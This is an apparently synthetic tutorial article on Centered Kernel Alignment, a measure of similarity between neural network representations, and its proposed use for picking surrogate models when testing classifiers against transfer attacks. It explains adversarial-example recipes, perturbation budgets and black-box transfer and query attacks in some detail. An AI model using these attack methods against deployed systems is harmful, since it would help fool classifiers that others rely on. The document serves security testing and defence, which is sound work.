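# Centered Kernel Alignment: measuring similarity between neural networks, and its use in choosing surrogate models for security tests

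## Activations, adversarial examples and surrogate models

Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly two neural networks arrange the same inputs in their internal activations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* to study questions such as whether networks trained from different random starting points learn similar things. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, proposed using it to choose surrogate models for security tests. A surrogate is a stand-in model on which the tester prepares adversarial examples, which are inputs made to fool a network.

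### What a layer's activations look like

GoogLeNet, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014, receives a photograph of a panda as a long list of numbers, the red, green and blue values of each pixel. Each layer turns the list it receives into a new list, and the last layer produces a score for each category the network can assign, such as "panda". The numbers computed between the input and the scores are the activations, and each position in a layer's list is a unit, or neuron.

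A researcher can feed the network $n$ photographs, called probe inputs, and record one layer's activations for each. The result is a matrix, the layer's representation of those photographs. Each row holds the activations for one photograph, such as the panda, and each column holds one unit's activations across all the photographs. The number of columns, $p$, is the layer's width. With 1,000 photographs and a layer of 512 units, the matrix has 1,000 rows and 512 columns. In convolutional networks such as GoogLeNet, a layer's activations for one picture form a block rather than a list. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual remedy, which is to flatten the block into a row.

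Suppose a second classifier processes the same 1,000 photographs. Comparing its matrix with the first one column by column is meaningless, because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. If units 3 and 7 swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network gives exactly the same output for every picture. A layer of only ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings, and training doesn't favour any of them. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting (2020)* notes that there is "no natural correspondence between hidden neurons across different neural networks".

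The widths may also differ, even between networks that compute the same function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the changes that leave the function of a network with one hidden layer untouched. One is to copy a unit and split its outgoing weight between the two copies, which widens the layer without changing any output. It is also unclear whether single units are the right things to match. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reports that the images that most strongly activated one unit had visible features in common, but so did the images that most strongly activated a random combination of units.

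The rows do correspond, since both matrices have a row for the same panda. Kornblith and colleagues measure how similar every pair of inputs is within each network, then compare the two tables of similarities. This shows, for example, whether both networks place the panda near a polar bear and far from a fire engine. Each table has $n$ rows and $n$ columns whatever the network's width, and reordering the units does not change it. CKA scores the agreement between two such tables.

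Outputs don't have this problem, because the score for "panda" means the same thing in both networks. Klabunde and colleagues therefore distinguish functional similarity, the similarity of outputs, from representational similarity, the similarity of internal activations. A tester ultimately cares about outputs because they determine whether an attack succeeds.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started with a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet labelled correctly. They added a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the network then labelled the image "gibbon" with high confidence, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) recounts.

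The recipe is short. Training a network requires a loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The attacker computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the picture, which shows for every input number whether raising or lowering it would make the answer worse. Then the attacker moves each number by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

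Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $J$ the loss. In the panda example, $\epsilon$ was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such small perturbations are enough because networks behave in a largely linear way, so many tiny changes add up. If a unit sums $N$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, changing each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by $\epsilon m N$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers. With an invented average weight of 0.01 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, the shift is about 10.5. Random noise has no such effect because its changes mostly cancel. In tests on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that one classifier was still 51% accurate under noise that made the digits hardly readable,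 while much smaller adversarial changes reduced the accuracy of the classifier they were made for to 0%.

An attack without a limit would be trivial, since the attacker could paint over the panda. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, a maximum size for the change, and an attack's success rate is hard to interpret without it. Commonly, no input number may change by more than $\epsilon$; other rules limit the change over the whole picture. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) follows the standard benchmark and allows 4/255 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten categories. These limits let each colour value in an image file change by at most four or eight steps out of 255.

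Attacks also differ in their aim. The attack on the panda was untargeted, so it pushed the network away from "panda" without aiming for "gibbon" in particular. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer beforehand. Szegedy and colleagues did this with another classifier, AlexNet, getting it to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". Targeted attacks are generally harder, so Fenaux and colleagues leave them out of their study.

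### What the attacker has access to

The recipe above uses the gradient, and computing the gradient requires the weights. An attacker who has the weights and the rest of the system's details is in the white-box setting. The US standards institute NIST (2025) contrasts this with the black-box setting, where the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works. It also describes a range of grey-box cases in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

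Someone without GoogLeNet's weights can still try to make it label a panda "gibbon" in two ways. The first is a query attack, in which the attacker submits altered panda images, observes the outputs and adjusts the images. If the system returns a confidence score for each category, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores change. If it returns only a label, the attacker has to search for where the label changes. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, while *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023) puts the number in the thousands for a perturbation that is still reasonably small. An operator can limit the rate of queries or watch for suspicious ones. Sometimes the attacker can't query the system at all. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of malware that must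 evade a classifier on the victim's side.

The attacker can instead download a different ImageNet classifier, compute the gradient there, build the altered panda and send the finished picture to GoogLeNet. The downloaded classifier is the surrogate model, GoogLeNet is the target model, and the method is called a transfer attack. *BlackboxBench* (2023) states it formally: find the perturbation within the budget that maximises the loss of the surrogate $f'$, then apply it unchanged to the target $f$. The attack isn't guaranteed to work, but it often does. Szegedy and colleagues reported the surprising finding that examples made for one network also fooled networks with other architectures or other training data.

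Attackers can obtain surrogates in several ways. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018), the attacker trains a surrogate on data resembling the target's training data, without querying the target. In *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023), the attacker cannot train a model and relies on public ones. Other attackers also send the target a few queries to improve or choose a surrogate, which Suya and colleagues call a hybrid attack.

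Fenaux and colleagues consider transfer attacks the most realistic threat because companies guard their models' weights and can limit queries. A case described by NIST gives some reason for caution. Real attackers trying to evade a commercial phishing-page detector had cropped, masked and blurred their images, without using any optimisation. Transfer attacks are feasible, but laboratory success rates do not show how often attackers use them.

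### Why a defender with full access uses surrogates

The owner of a target model has its weights and can run a white-box attack on it at any time. Demontis and colleagues describe this test as giving an empirical upper bound on the damage. If the weights stay secret, that bound can be far above what an outsider could do, which is why an owner might also test the target with attacks made on a different model.

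In *PubDef*, Sitawarin and colleagues trained classifiers to resist adversarial examples prepared in advance on a few public models. They then attacked each classifier with 264 transfer attacks, one for every combination of 24 public surrogates and 11 attack methods. Under the most damaging of these, an ordinary ImageNet classifier fell from 80.4% accuracy to 0%, while the PubDef version kept about 63%. A white-box attack with enough steps also reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%, so a tester who ran only white-box attacks would score both models the same and miss PubDef's advantage for an owner who can keep the weights secret.

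How well an outsider's attack works depends on the surrogate. *TransferBreaker* (2026) measured this in speech recognition, using a fine-tuned version of Whisper as the target. Attacks prepared on the public base model produced a word error rate of 24.2%. Attacks prepared on a surrogate that shared the target's training data, architecture and settings, but not its random seed, produced 48.6%. The white-box attack produced 57.5%. The target therefore looks about twice as vulnerable with the second surrogate as with the first, and even the second somewhat understates its vulnerability to a white-box attack.

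### Average risk and worst-case risk

Researchers usually summarize such a test by the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the target gives a wrong (or, for a chatbot, unsafe) output. For classifiers, they normally count only inputs that the target got right before the attack, because ordinary mistakes would otherwise inflate the rate. The defended CIFAR-10 models in Fenaux and colleagues' paper mislabel 12.28% of pictures without an attack, so an error of 15.68% under attack is an increase of only 3.4 percentage points.

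A tester who uses several surrogates gets a success rate from each and needs to know what to do with those rates. In a small early experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, the target was a classifier of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 200 units each.

| Model on which the attack was made | Average distortion | Digits the target got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, weak regularisation | 0.062 | 3.9% |
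| Linear classifier, medium regularisation | 0.1 | 27.3% |
| Linear classifier, strong regularisation | 0.14 | 47% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.058 | 6.6% |
| Classifier on top of an autoencoder | 0.086 | 6.6% |
| The target itself (white-box) | 0.065 | 100% |

Averaged over the five surrogates, the success rate is about 18%. The worst is 47%. Both are correct descriptions of the same target, and they answer different questions. Write $\mathrm{ASR}(s,t)$ for the success rate of attacks made on surrogate $s$ against target $t$, and $\pi(s)$ for the probability that an attacker uses $s$. Then

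$$\text{average risk} = \sum_s \pi(s)\,\mathrm{ASR}(s,t), \qquad \text{worst-case risk} = \max_s \mathrm{ASR}(s,t)$$

Average risk suits an organisation that expects many unselective attackers and wants to forecast losses, while worst-case risk suits one that fears a single capable attacker who will find the best surrogate. Sitawarin and colleagues report the worst case, and defend the choice by noting that an attacker can identify a good surrogate with a limited number of queries.

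The success rates in the table can mislead because they don't account for distortion. The surrogate behind the 47% figure needed more than twice the distortion of the weakest one, which explains part of its success. Maho and colleagues object to bare success rates for this reason, and compare attacks by the distortion they need. On their scale, 0 means that a transfer attack does as well as a query attack on the same target, and 1 means that it does as well as a white-box attack. Across 48 ImageNet models, the average surrogate scored below 0. The best single surrogate for a target scored above 0 but under 0.5, and choosing the best surrogate for each image raised the score to around 0.5. Transfer attacks are therefore a real threat when the attacker chooses the surrogate well, though choosing at random often wastes effort.

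The average and the maximum also behave differently when the tester can try only a few surrogates. A random sample drawn according to $\pi$ gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the average. It gives only a lower bound on the maximum, because the sample may not include the strongest surrogate. For example, three random picks from 24 candidates include the strongest with a probability of one in eight. Leaving out a whole class of surrogates is worse. In their comparison of 181 image classifiers, Fenaux and colleagues found that earlier evaluations had used only undefended surrogates, which have no special protection against adversarial examples. Against defended CIFAR-10 targets, the best attack from an undefended surrogate raised the error by 4.61 percentage points, while the best attack from a defended surrogate raised it by 17.19 points, or 3.73 times as much.

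A tester cannot try every possible surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues wanted to use each defended model as a surrogate against all the others, but this required more computation than they had, even with a fixed list of models. An attacker's choice of models is open-ended, so the tester needs a way to decide in advance, with little computation, which surrogates are worth testing. Obvious criteria are not a safe guide. The same researchers found no dependable relation between how robust a surrogate is and how well its attacks transfer.

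Unlike the attacker, a tester can record the target's activations and compare them with those of a candidate surrogate. This comparison requires only a set of ordinary photographs and no attack on either model. But whether an adversarial example made on the surrogate also fools the target depends on how the target responds to a small change in a direction computed on the surrogate. It is therefore unclear whether a similarity score computed on ordinary photographs can help the tester choose surrogates.

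## How CKA is computed from activations

Computing a CKA score from two sets of activations is short enough to follow by hand in an example with four photographs and two units per layer.

Let the photographs show a panda by day, a polar bear at night, a fire engine by day and a bus at night. In the first network, one unit has an activation of 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, and the other has 1 for day and −1 for night. The second network has the same two units, except that its day-and-night unit responds $s$ times as strongly. With one row per photograph, the two representations are

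$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\\ -1 & -1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & s\\ 1 & -s\\ -1 & s\\ -1 & -s\end{pmatrix}$$

### Recording the activations

Both matrices must list the photographs in the same order, but the photographs need no labels. With $s = 1$, the two representations are identical and CKA is 1. Swapping the panda and the polar bear in $Y$ then lowers CKA to 0.5.

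The output of a convolutional layer can be arranged into a matrix for CKA in several ways. Suppose a layer produces, for each photograph, a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 512 numbers (channels) at each position. For 1,000 photographs, flattening each grid into a single row gives a matrix with 1,000 rows and 25,088 columns. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik et al., 2021) instead gives every position its own row, which here would make 49,000 rows and 512 columns. The paper does this to fit a layer that joins the first half of one network to the second half of another, but the same reshaping works for CKA if both layers have the same grid. A third option is to average each channel over the grid, which gives 1,000 rows and 512 columns. The choice can change the score, because moving a panda from the left of a picture to the right may change the flattened row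 a lot and the averaged row very little.

For language models, a row can stand for a single token (a word or piece of a word). Kornblith and colleagues did this for translation models and got 75,804 rows from 3,000 sentences.

### Gram matrices and kernels

The next step is to measure how similar each network makes every pair of photographs. The usual measure is the dot product of their rows: multiply the activations unit by unit and add up the products. The $n$ by $n$ table of these dot products is the Gram matrix, $K = XX^\top$ for the first network and $L = YY^\top$ for the second. With $s = 3$,

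$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2&0&0&-2\\ 0&2&-2&0\\ 0&-2&2&0\\ -2&0&0&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 10&-8&8&-10\\ -8&10&-10&8\\ 8&-10&10&-8\\ -10&8&-8&10\end{pmatrix}$$

The top row of each table shows the panda's similarities. In the first network, the panda has a similarity of 0 with both the polar bear and the fire engine, because it shares one property with each and differs in the other. In the second network, time of day dominates, so the panda has a similarity of 8 with the fire engine and −8 with the polar bear.

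The dot product is the simplest example of a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs and behaves like a dot product, possibly after some transformation of the activations. The main alternative to this linear kernel is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

$$k(x_i, x_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The RBF kernel equals 1 for two identical rows and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how fast it falls, so with a small $\sigma$ only close neighbours count as similar. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs. They found that the RBF and linear kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and mainly used the linear one. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) report in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial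 Neural Networks* that almost everyone else does the same.

### Centring

The tester then centres both tables with the matrix

$$H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $n$ ones. For four photographs, $H$ has ¾ on the diagonal and −¼ everywhere else. The product $HKH$ is the table $K$ with the mean of its row and the mean of its column subtracted from each entry, and the mean of the whole table added back. With the linear kernel, this is the same as subtracting each unit's average activation before taking dot products. Every unit in the example already averages zero, so centring changes nothing there.

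Centring usually matters a great deal. Suppose one network has only the animal-and-vehicle unit, another has only the day-and-night unit, and we add 10 to every activation. The activations are now 11, 11, 9, 9 in the first network and 11, 9, 11, 9 in the second. Without centring, the score is 0.98, because all the activations are large and positive. With centring it is 0, which is right, since knowing one unit's activation doesn't help predict the other's. Many real layers output only zeros and positive numbers, so their units have averages above zero.

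Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, tested the effect of centring when choosing a kernel for a learning algorithm. They compared each kernel's Gram matrix with an ideal one built from the correct labels, then measured how strongly the similarity between the two correlated with accuracy. On one of their five datasets, the correlation was 0.95 with centring and −0.45 without it. On the other four, it was strongly positive either way, and centring raised it by at most 0.10.

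### HSIC and the normalising term

The agreement between the two centred tables is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC):

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

The trace, written tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here it equals the total you get by multiplying the two centred tables entry by entry and adding the products. A pair of photographs raises the total if its entry has the same sign in both centred tables, and lowers it if the signs differ. In the example with $s = 3$, the total is 160, and dividing by $(4-1)^2 = 9$ gives an HSIC of about 17.8.

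That number depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation in $Y$ would quadruple it, though the arrangement of the photographs would be the same. CKA removes the scale by dividing by the HSIC of each table with itself:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)^{1/2}\;\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)^{1/2}}$$

The factors of $(n-1)^2$ cancel. In the example, the sums of squared entries are 32 for $K$ and 1,312 for $L$, so CKA is $160/\sqrt{32 \times 1312} \approx 0.78$.

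*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA geometrically. If each centred table is treated as one long list of numbers, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. In the example, the angle is about 39 degrees. Cortes and colleagues prove that this cosine is never negative, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

Two representations can be related and still have a CKA score of 0. Suppose a unit has activations −2, −1, 1 and 2 on four photographs, and a unit in another network has their squares, 4, 1, 1 and 4. The first unit completely determines the second, but their linear CKA is 0 because the linear kernel detects only straight-line relations. The RBF kernel can also detect curved ones.

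### The linear form, and a common misprint

With the linear kernel, the tester can skip the $n$ by $n$ tables. If the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are centred, then $\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top) = \lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2$, because moving the last matrix in a product to the front does not change the trace. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA becomes

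$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

Each entry of $Y^\top X$ measures how much a unit in one network and a unit in the other vary together across the photographs. Linear CKA is the sum of the squares of these entries, suitably scaled. It can also be read as the agreement between two tables of similarities between photographs, one for each network.

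Which form takes less computation depends on the number of units in each layer. For 1,000 photographs and two layers of 512 units, $Y^\top X$ has 262,144 entries and each Gram matrix has a million. For two flattened convolutional layers of 25,088 units, $Y^\top X$ has about 629 million entries, so the Gram matrices, which still have a million each, are the better choice.

Only the numerator contains a square, which is easy to get wrong. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, for example, prints the formula with both norms in the denominator squared too. With that version, $X$ compared with itself would score $32/(32 \times 32)$, or about 0.03, instead of 1. The score would also depend on the scale of the activations, but the same passage describes CKA as invariant to scaling, so the extra squares are presumably a slip and not a different measure. Comparing a representation with itself will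 reveal this mistake in CKA code.

### Stretching and rotating a representation

The linear form makes it easy to see what happens to the example as $s$ changes. $Y^\top X$ has 4 and $4s$ on its diagonal, $X^\top X$ has 4 and 4, and $Y^\top Y$ has 4 and $4s^2$; all the other entries are zero. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{16(1+s^2)}{4\sqrt{2}\cdot 4\sqrt{1+s^4}} = \frac{1+s^2}{\sqrt{2(1+s^4)}}$$

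The score is 1 at $s = 1$, 0.86 at $s = 2$ and 0.78 at $s = 3$, and it approaches 0.71 as $s$ grows. It falls no further because the day-and-night distinction still accounts for half the variance in $X$, even when it accounts for nearly all the variance in $Y$.

Both networks still separate animals from vehicles and day from night. The layer after $Y$ could undo the stretch by dividing the weights on the second unit by $s$, so a score below 1 does not imply different outputs. Copying a unit and splitting its outgoing weight between the copies also leaves the outputs unchanged, but it can lower CKA. If the second network had two identical, unstretched day-and-night units, CKA would be 0.95.

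Rotation, unlike the stretch in $Y$, does not change CKA. Turning the four points of $X$ by 45 degrees around the origin gives the rows (1.41, 0), (0, −1.41), (0, 1.41) and (−1.41, 0). Each unit used to respond to every photograph and now responds to only two, so a unit-by-unit comparison makes this look like another network. But the dot products between rows are unchanged. The panda still has 2 with itself, 0 with the polar bear and the fire engine, and −2 with the bus. The Gram matrix is still $K$, so the rotated representation scores 1 against $X$ and 0.78 against $Y$.

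Linear CKA is invariant to orthogonal transformations, which are combinations of rotations and reflections and include reordering the units. It is also invariant to multiplying all activations by the same positive number and, because of the centring, to adding a constant to any unit's activations. RBF CKA has the same invariances if $\sigma$ scales with the distances between inputs, as it does when the tester sets it in proportion to the median distance.

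Neither version is invariant to all invertible linear maps, which are the ways of recombining a layer's units that a second linear map could reverse. Stretching a single unit is one example. An index cannot ignore rotations, reflections and the separate rescaling of units without also ignoring every other invertible linear map, because every such map consists of a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes, and another rotation or reflection.

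### Why CKA is not invariant to all invertible linear maps

According to Kornblith and colleagues, Raghu and co-workers argued in 2017 that a similarity index should ignore any invertible linear map $A$ of the activations, because the next layer can absorb its inverse. If the activations change from $X$ to $XA$ and the next layer's weights change from $W$ to $A^{-1}W$, then $XA\,A^{-1}W = XW$ and the network computes the same outputs.

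Kornblith and colleagues object that such an index has nothing left to measure once the layer is at least as wide as the number of inputs. With two photographs and two units, let

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 5&1\\2&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Since $X$ is the identity matrix, $XA = Y$ when $A = Y$, and this $A$ is invertible. An index that is invariant to invertible linear maps must therefore treat $X$ and $Y$ as the same representation. The same is true of any other pair of invertible matrices of this size.

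The general proof extends this idea. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two representations with $n$ rows and $p \geq n$ columns, and suppose that no row in either is a weighted sum of the others. Add $p - n$ further rows to each, chosen so that the enlarged matrices $X'$ and $Y'$ are square and invertible. Then $A = X'^{-1}Y'$ is an invertible map with $XA = Y$. If the index $s$ ignores such maps, then for any third representation $Z$,

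$$s(X,Z) = s(XA,Z) = s(Y,Z)$$

All representations of this kind, with $p \geq n$, get the same score against $Z$, whether or not the networks have learned similar things. Ordinary networks can meet this condition. For example, a convolutional layer with 16 channels on a 32 by 32 grid produces 16,384 activations per image, which is more than the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set.

Using more inputs would avoid this problem, but it would not answer Kornblith and colleagues' other objection, which is that training depends on the scale of the different directions in a representation. Even in a linear model, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Networks trained from different random starting points also develop similar directions of large variation, so scale seems to carry information that an index should keep. Rotations, by contrast, do not affect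 the course of gradient descent in the linear case.

I find it hard to call either side simply right, because they want the index for different things.

 Raghu and co-workers' argument concerns what later layers could compute from a representation, while Kornblith and colleagues' concerns what training tends to produce.

### CCA, SVCCA and the same-layer test

Raghu and co-workers started from canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds a weighted sum of the first network's units and a weighted sum of the second network's units that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds the next best pair of sums, uncorrelated with those already found, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. The score is the mean of these correlations, or of their squares. CCA is invariant to all invertible linear maps, so it gives $X$ and the stretched $Y$ a score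 of 1 for any nonzero $s$.

Because CCA counts every direction equally, directions that are mostly noise can dominate the result. Raghu and co-workers proposed singular vector CCA (SVCCA) to address this. SVCCA keeps only the directions in which a representation varies most, usually enough to account for 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA to them. At $s = 10$ the day-and-night unit accounts for just over 99% of the variance in $Y$, so SVCCA drops the animal-and-vehicle unit. It still gives a score of 1, because the one direction left in $Y$ has a perfect match in $X$.

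CKA handles weak directions more gradually. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA equals

$$\frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_X^i\lambda_Y^j\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

where the $u$ are the eigenvectors of the two centred Gram matrices, which are the separate patterns of variation across the inputs, and the $\lambda$ are the eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each pattern accounts for. The mean squared CCA correlation has the same overlaps $\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2$ but no $\lambda$. In the example, the eigenvalues are 4 and 4 for $X$, and 4 and 36 for $Y$ at $s = 3$. A pattern with a small eigenvalue in either network contributes very little to CKA, however well it matches.

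To compare the indexes, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they used each index to find the most similar layer in another copy. A good index should match layers at the same depth. They left out the final layer of class scores, which left nine layers, so a random guess would be right about one time in nine.

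| Index | Same layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC, without normalisation | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, $\sigma$ = 0.2 × median distance | 80.6% |
| RBF CKA, $\sigma$ = 0.8 × median distance | 99.3% |

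CCA did no better than guessing, and SVCCA did not reveal the order of the layers at other thresholds either. Linear HSIC and linear CKA have the same numerator, so the HSIC result shows how much the normalising term contributes.

CKA's large advantage in the first test disappeared in a second test on Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten translation models with 12 sublayers each and recorded activations at four points within the sublayers. Every index did far better than guessing. Linear CKA found the right sublayer between 73.6% and 95.6% of the time, depending on the recording point, and CCA with squared correlations beat it at three of the four points. Each test compared networks that shared a single design, but a tester choosing a surrogate has to rank networks that may differ in architecture, training data and many other ways.

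### Layer-by-layer heatmaps

Comparing two networks yields a CKA score for each pair of layers, one from each network. Researchers usually display these scores as a heatmap, a grid whose rows are the layers of one network, whose columns are the layers of the other, and whose colours show the scores. For two networks with the same architecture, a bright diagonal means that layers at the same depth are the most similar.

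A heatmap can also compare the layers of a single network. Kornblith and colleagues did this for plain convolutional networks of increasing depth. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, which suggested that they were doing little. The researchers confirmed this by training a simple classifier on each layer's activations and finding that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. The deepest network was also less accurate than a much shallower one, at 91.3% against 94.8%.

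Comparing different networks, Kornblith and colleagues found that the early layers of models trained on CIFAR-10 resembled those of models trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, but the later layers did not. Wider networks were more similar to one another than narrow ones were. The researchers also computed CKA separately within each CIFAR-10 category and averaged the results. The scores were close to the ordinary ones, which suggests that the similarity does not come only from both networks grouping pictures by category.

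To compare candidate surrogates by a single number, a tester has to summarize each heatmap, for example by taking the score of one chosen layer, averaging the diagonal, or matching each layer with its best counterpart in the other network. If the architectures differ, there may be no obvious diagonal to average. The CKA formula doesn't specify which method to use, and two testers who use different methods can rank the same candidates differently.

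### Origins and variants

Most of the mathematics behind CKA was developed long before it was applied to neural networks. In *On Kernel-Target Alignment* (2001), Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues defined the alignment of two kernels as the cosine between their Gram matrices, without centring. They compared a kernel's Gram matrix with one made from the labels to measure how well the kernel suited a classification task. Arthur Gretton and colleagues proposed HSIC in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (2005) to test whether two sets of variables are independent. Cortes and colleagues then added centring to kernel alignment, which gives the formula for CKA. With a linear kernel, CKA is the same as the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier published in 1976 for comparing data tables. Kornblith and colleagues applied the measure to neural networks and argued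 for its invariances.

Several different quantities are called CKA. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, examined the code accompanying five papers and needed 12 names to distinguish the versions of CKA in it. The versions differ in which kernel they use, how they estimate HSIC from a limited number of inputs, and how they transform the final score. The usual estimator of HSIC is biased, so some packages use an unbiased one by Song and co-workers or a less biased one by Lange and co-workers. Other packages report the arccosine of CKA, which is an angle and satisfies the mathematical rules for a distance.

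The four photographs show how much this can matter. Every row below compares the same $X$ and $Y$ with $s = 3$.

| Version | Result | Value for identical representations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear kernel, usual HSIC | 0.78 | 1 |
| Linear kernel, Lange's estimator | 0.66 | 1 |
| Linear kernel, Song's estimator | 0.59 | 1 |
| RBF kernel, $\sigma$ = 0.8 × median distance | 0.77 | 1 |
| RBF kernel, $\sigma$ = 0.2 × median distance | 0.97 | 1 |
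| Arccosine of the usual linear score | 0.67 | 0 |
| One minus the usual linear score | 0.22 | 0 |

Four inputs are far too few for a real comparison, and they exaggerate the differences between estimators. But Cloos and colleagues also found large differences with 40 inputs and 20 units. They generated random datasets, made a noisy copy of each at ten levels of noise, and scored all 100 pairs with the different versions. The scores for a single pair varied widely between versions. No simple conversion made the scores match, because the gap between two versions could be much larger for one pair of datasets than for another.

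Some variants change what CKA compares. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula for one, CKNNA, which counts only pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both networks. It therefore measures whether the two networks place the same inputs very close together, and ignores how they arrange the rest.

A CKA score is hard to interpret or reproduce without the details of its calculation. In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) use CKA as their example of a measure that is not fully specified by its name, and ask for the HSIC estimator and any later transformation to be stated. A tester comparing surrogates would also need to report the kernel and its bandwidth, the layers, the treatment of convolutional activations and the probe inputs, and to keep them all the same for every candidate.

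## How width and the number of inputs change the score

Two unrelated layers can get a CKA score close to 1 under the usual estimator when the layers are wide and the tester uses only a few inputs. A candidate surrogate may therefore score well against the target simply because its layer is wide.

### Why unrelated layers get a high score

The cause is the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which holds each photograph's similarity to itself. That similarity is large in any network, so the diagonals of two Gram matrices agree even if the other entries differ.

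Suppose every activation in $X$ and $Y$ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the layers have widths $p_1$ and $p_2$. A photograph's dot product with itself in $X$ is a sum of $p_1$ squares, which comes to about $p_1$. Its dot product with another photograph is a sum of $p_1$ products that are as often negative as positive, so it averages 0 and its square averages $p_1$. The Gram matrix $K$ has $n$ entries of the first kind and nearly $n^2$ of the second, so its squared entries add up to about $np_1^2 + n^2p_1 = np_1(n+p_1)$. The same holds for $L$ with $p_2$. When we multiply the two tables entry by entry, the diagonal contributes $np_1p_2$ and the other products cancel on average. Therefore

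$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{np_1p_2}{\sqrt{np_1(n+p_1)}\sqrt{np_2(n+p_2)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+n/p_1)(1+n/p_2)}}$$

When both layers have width $p$, this is $p/(n+p)$. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula as the limit for large $n$ and large widths. Two layers of 2,048 units that share nothing score about 0.67 on 1,000 photographs.

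| Width of both layers | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 2,048 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 25,088 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

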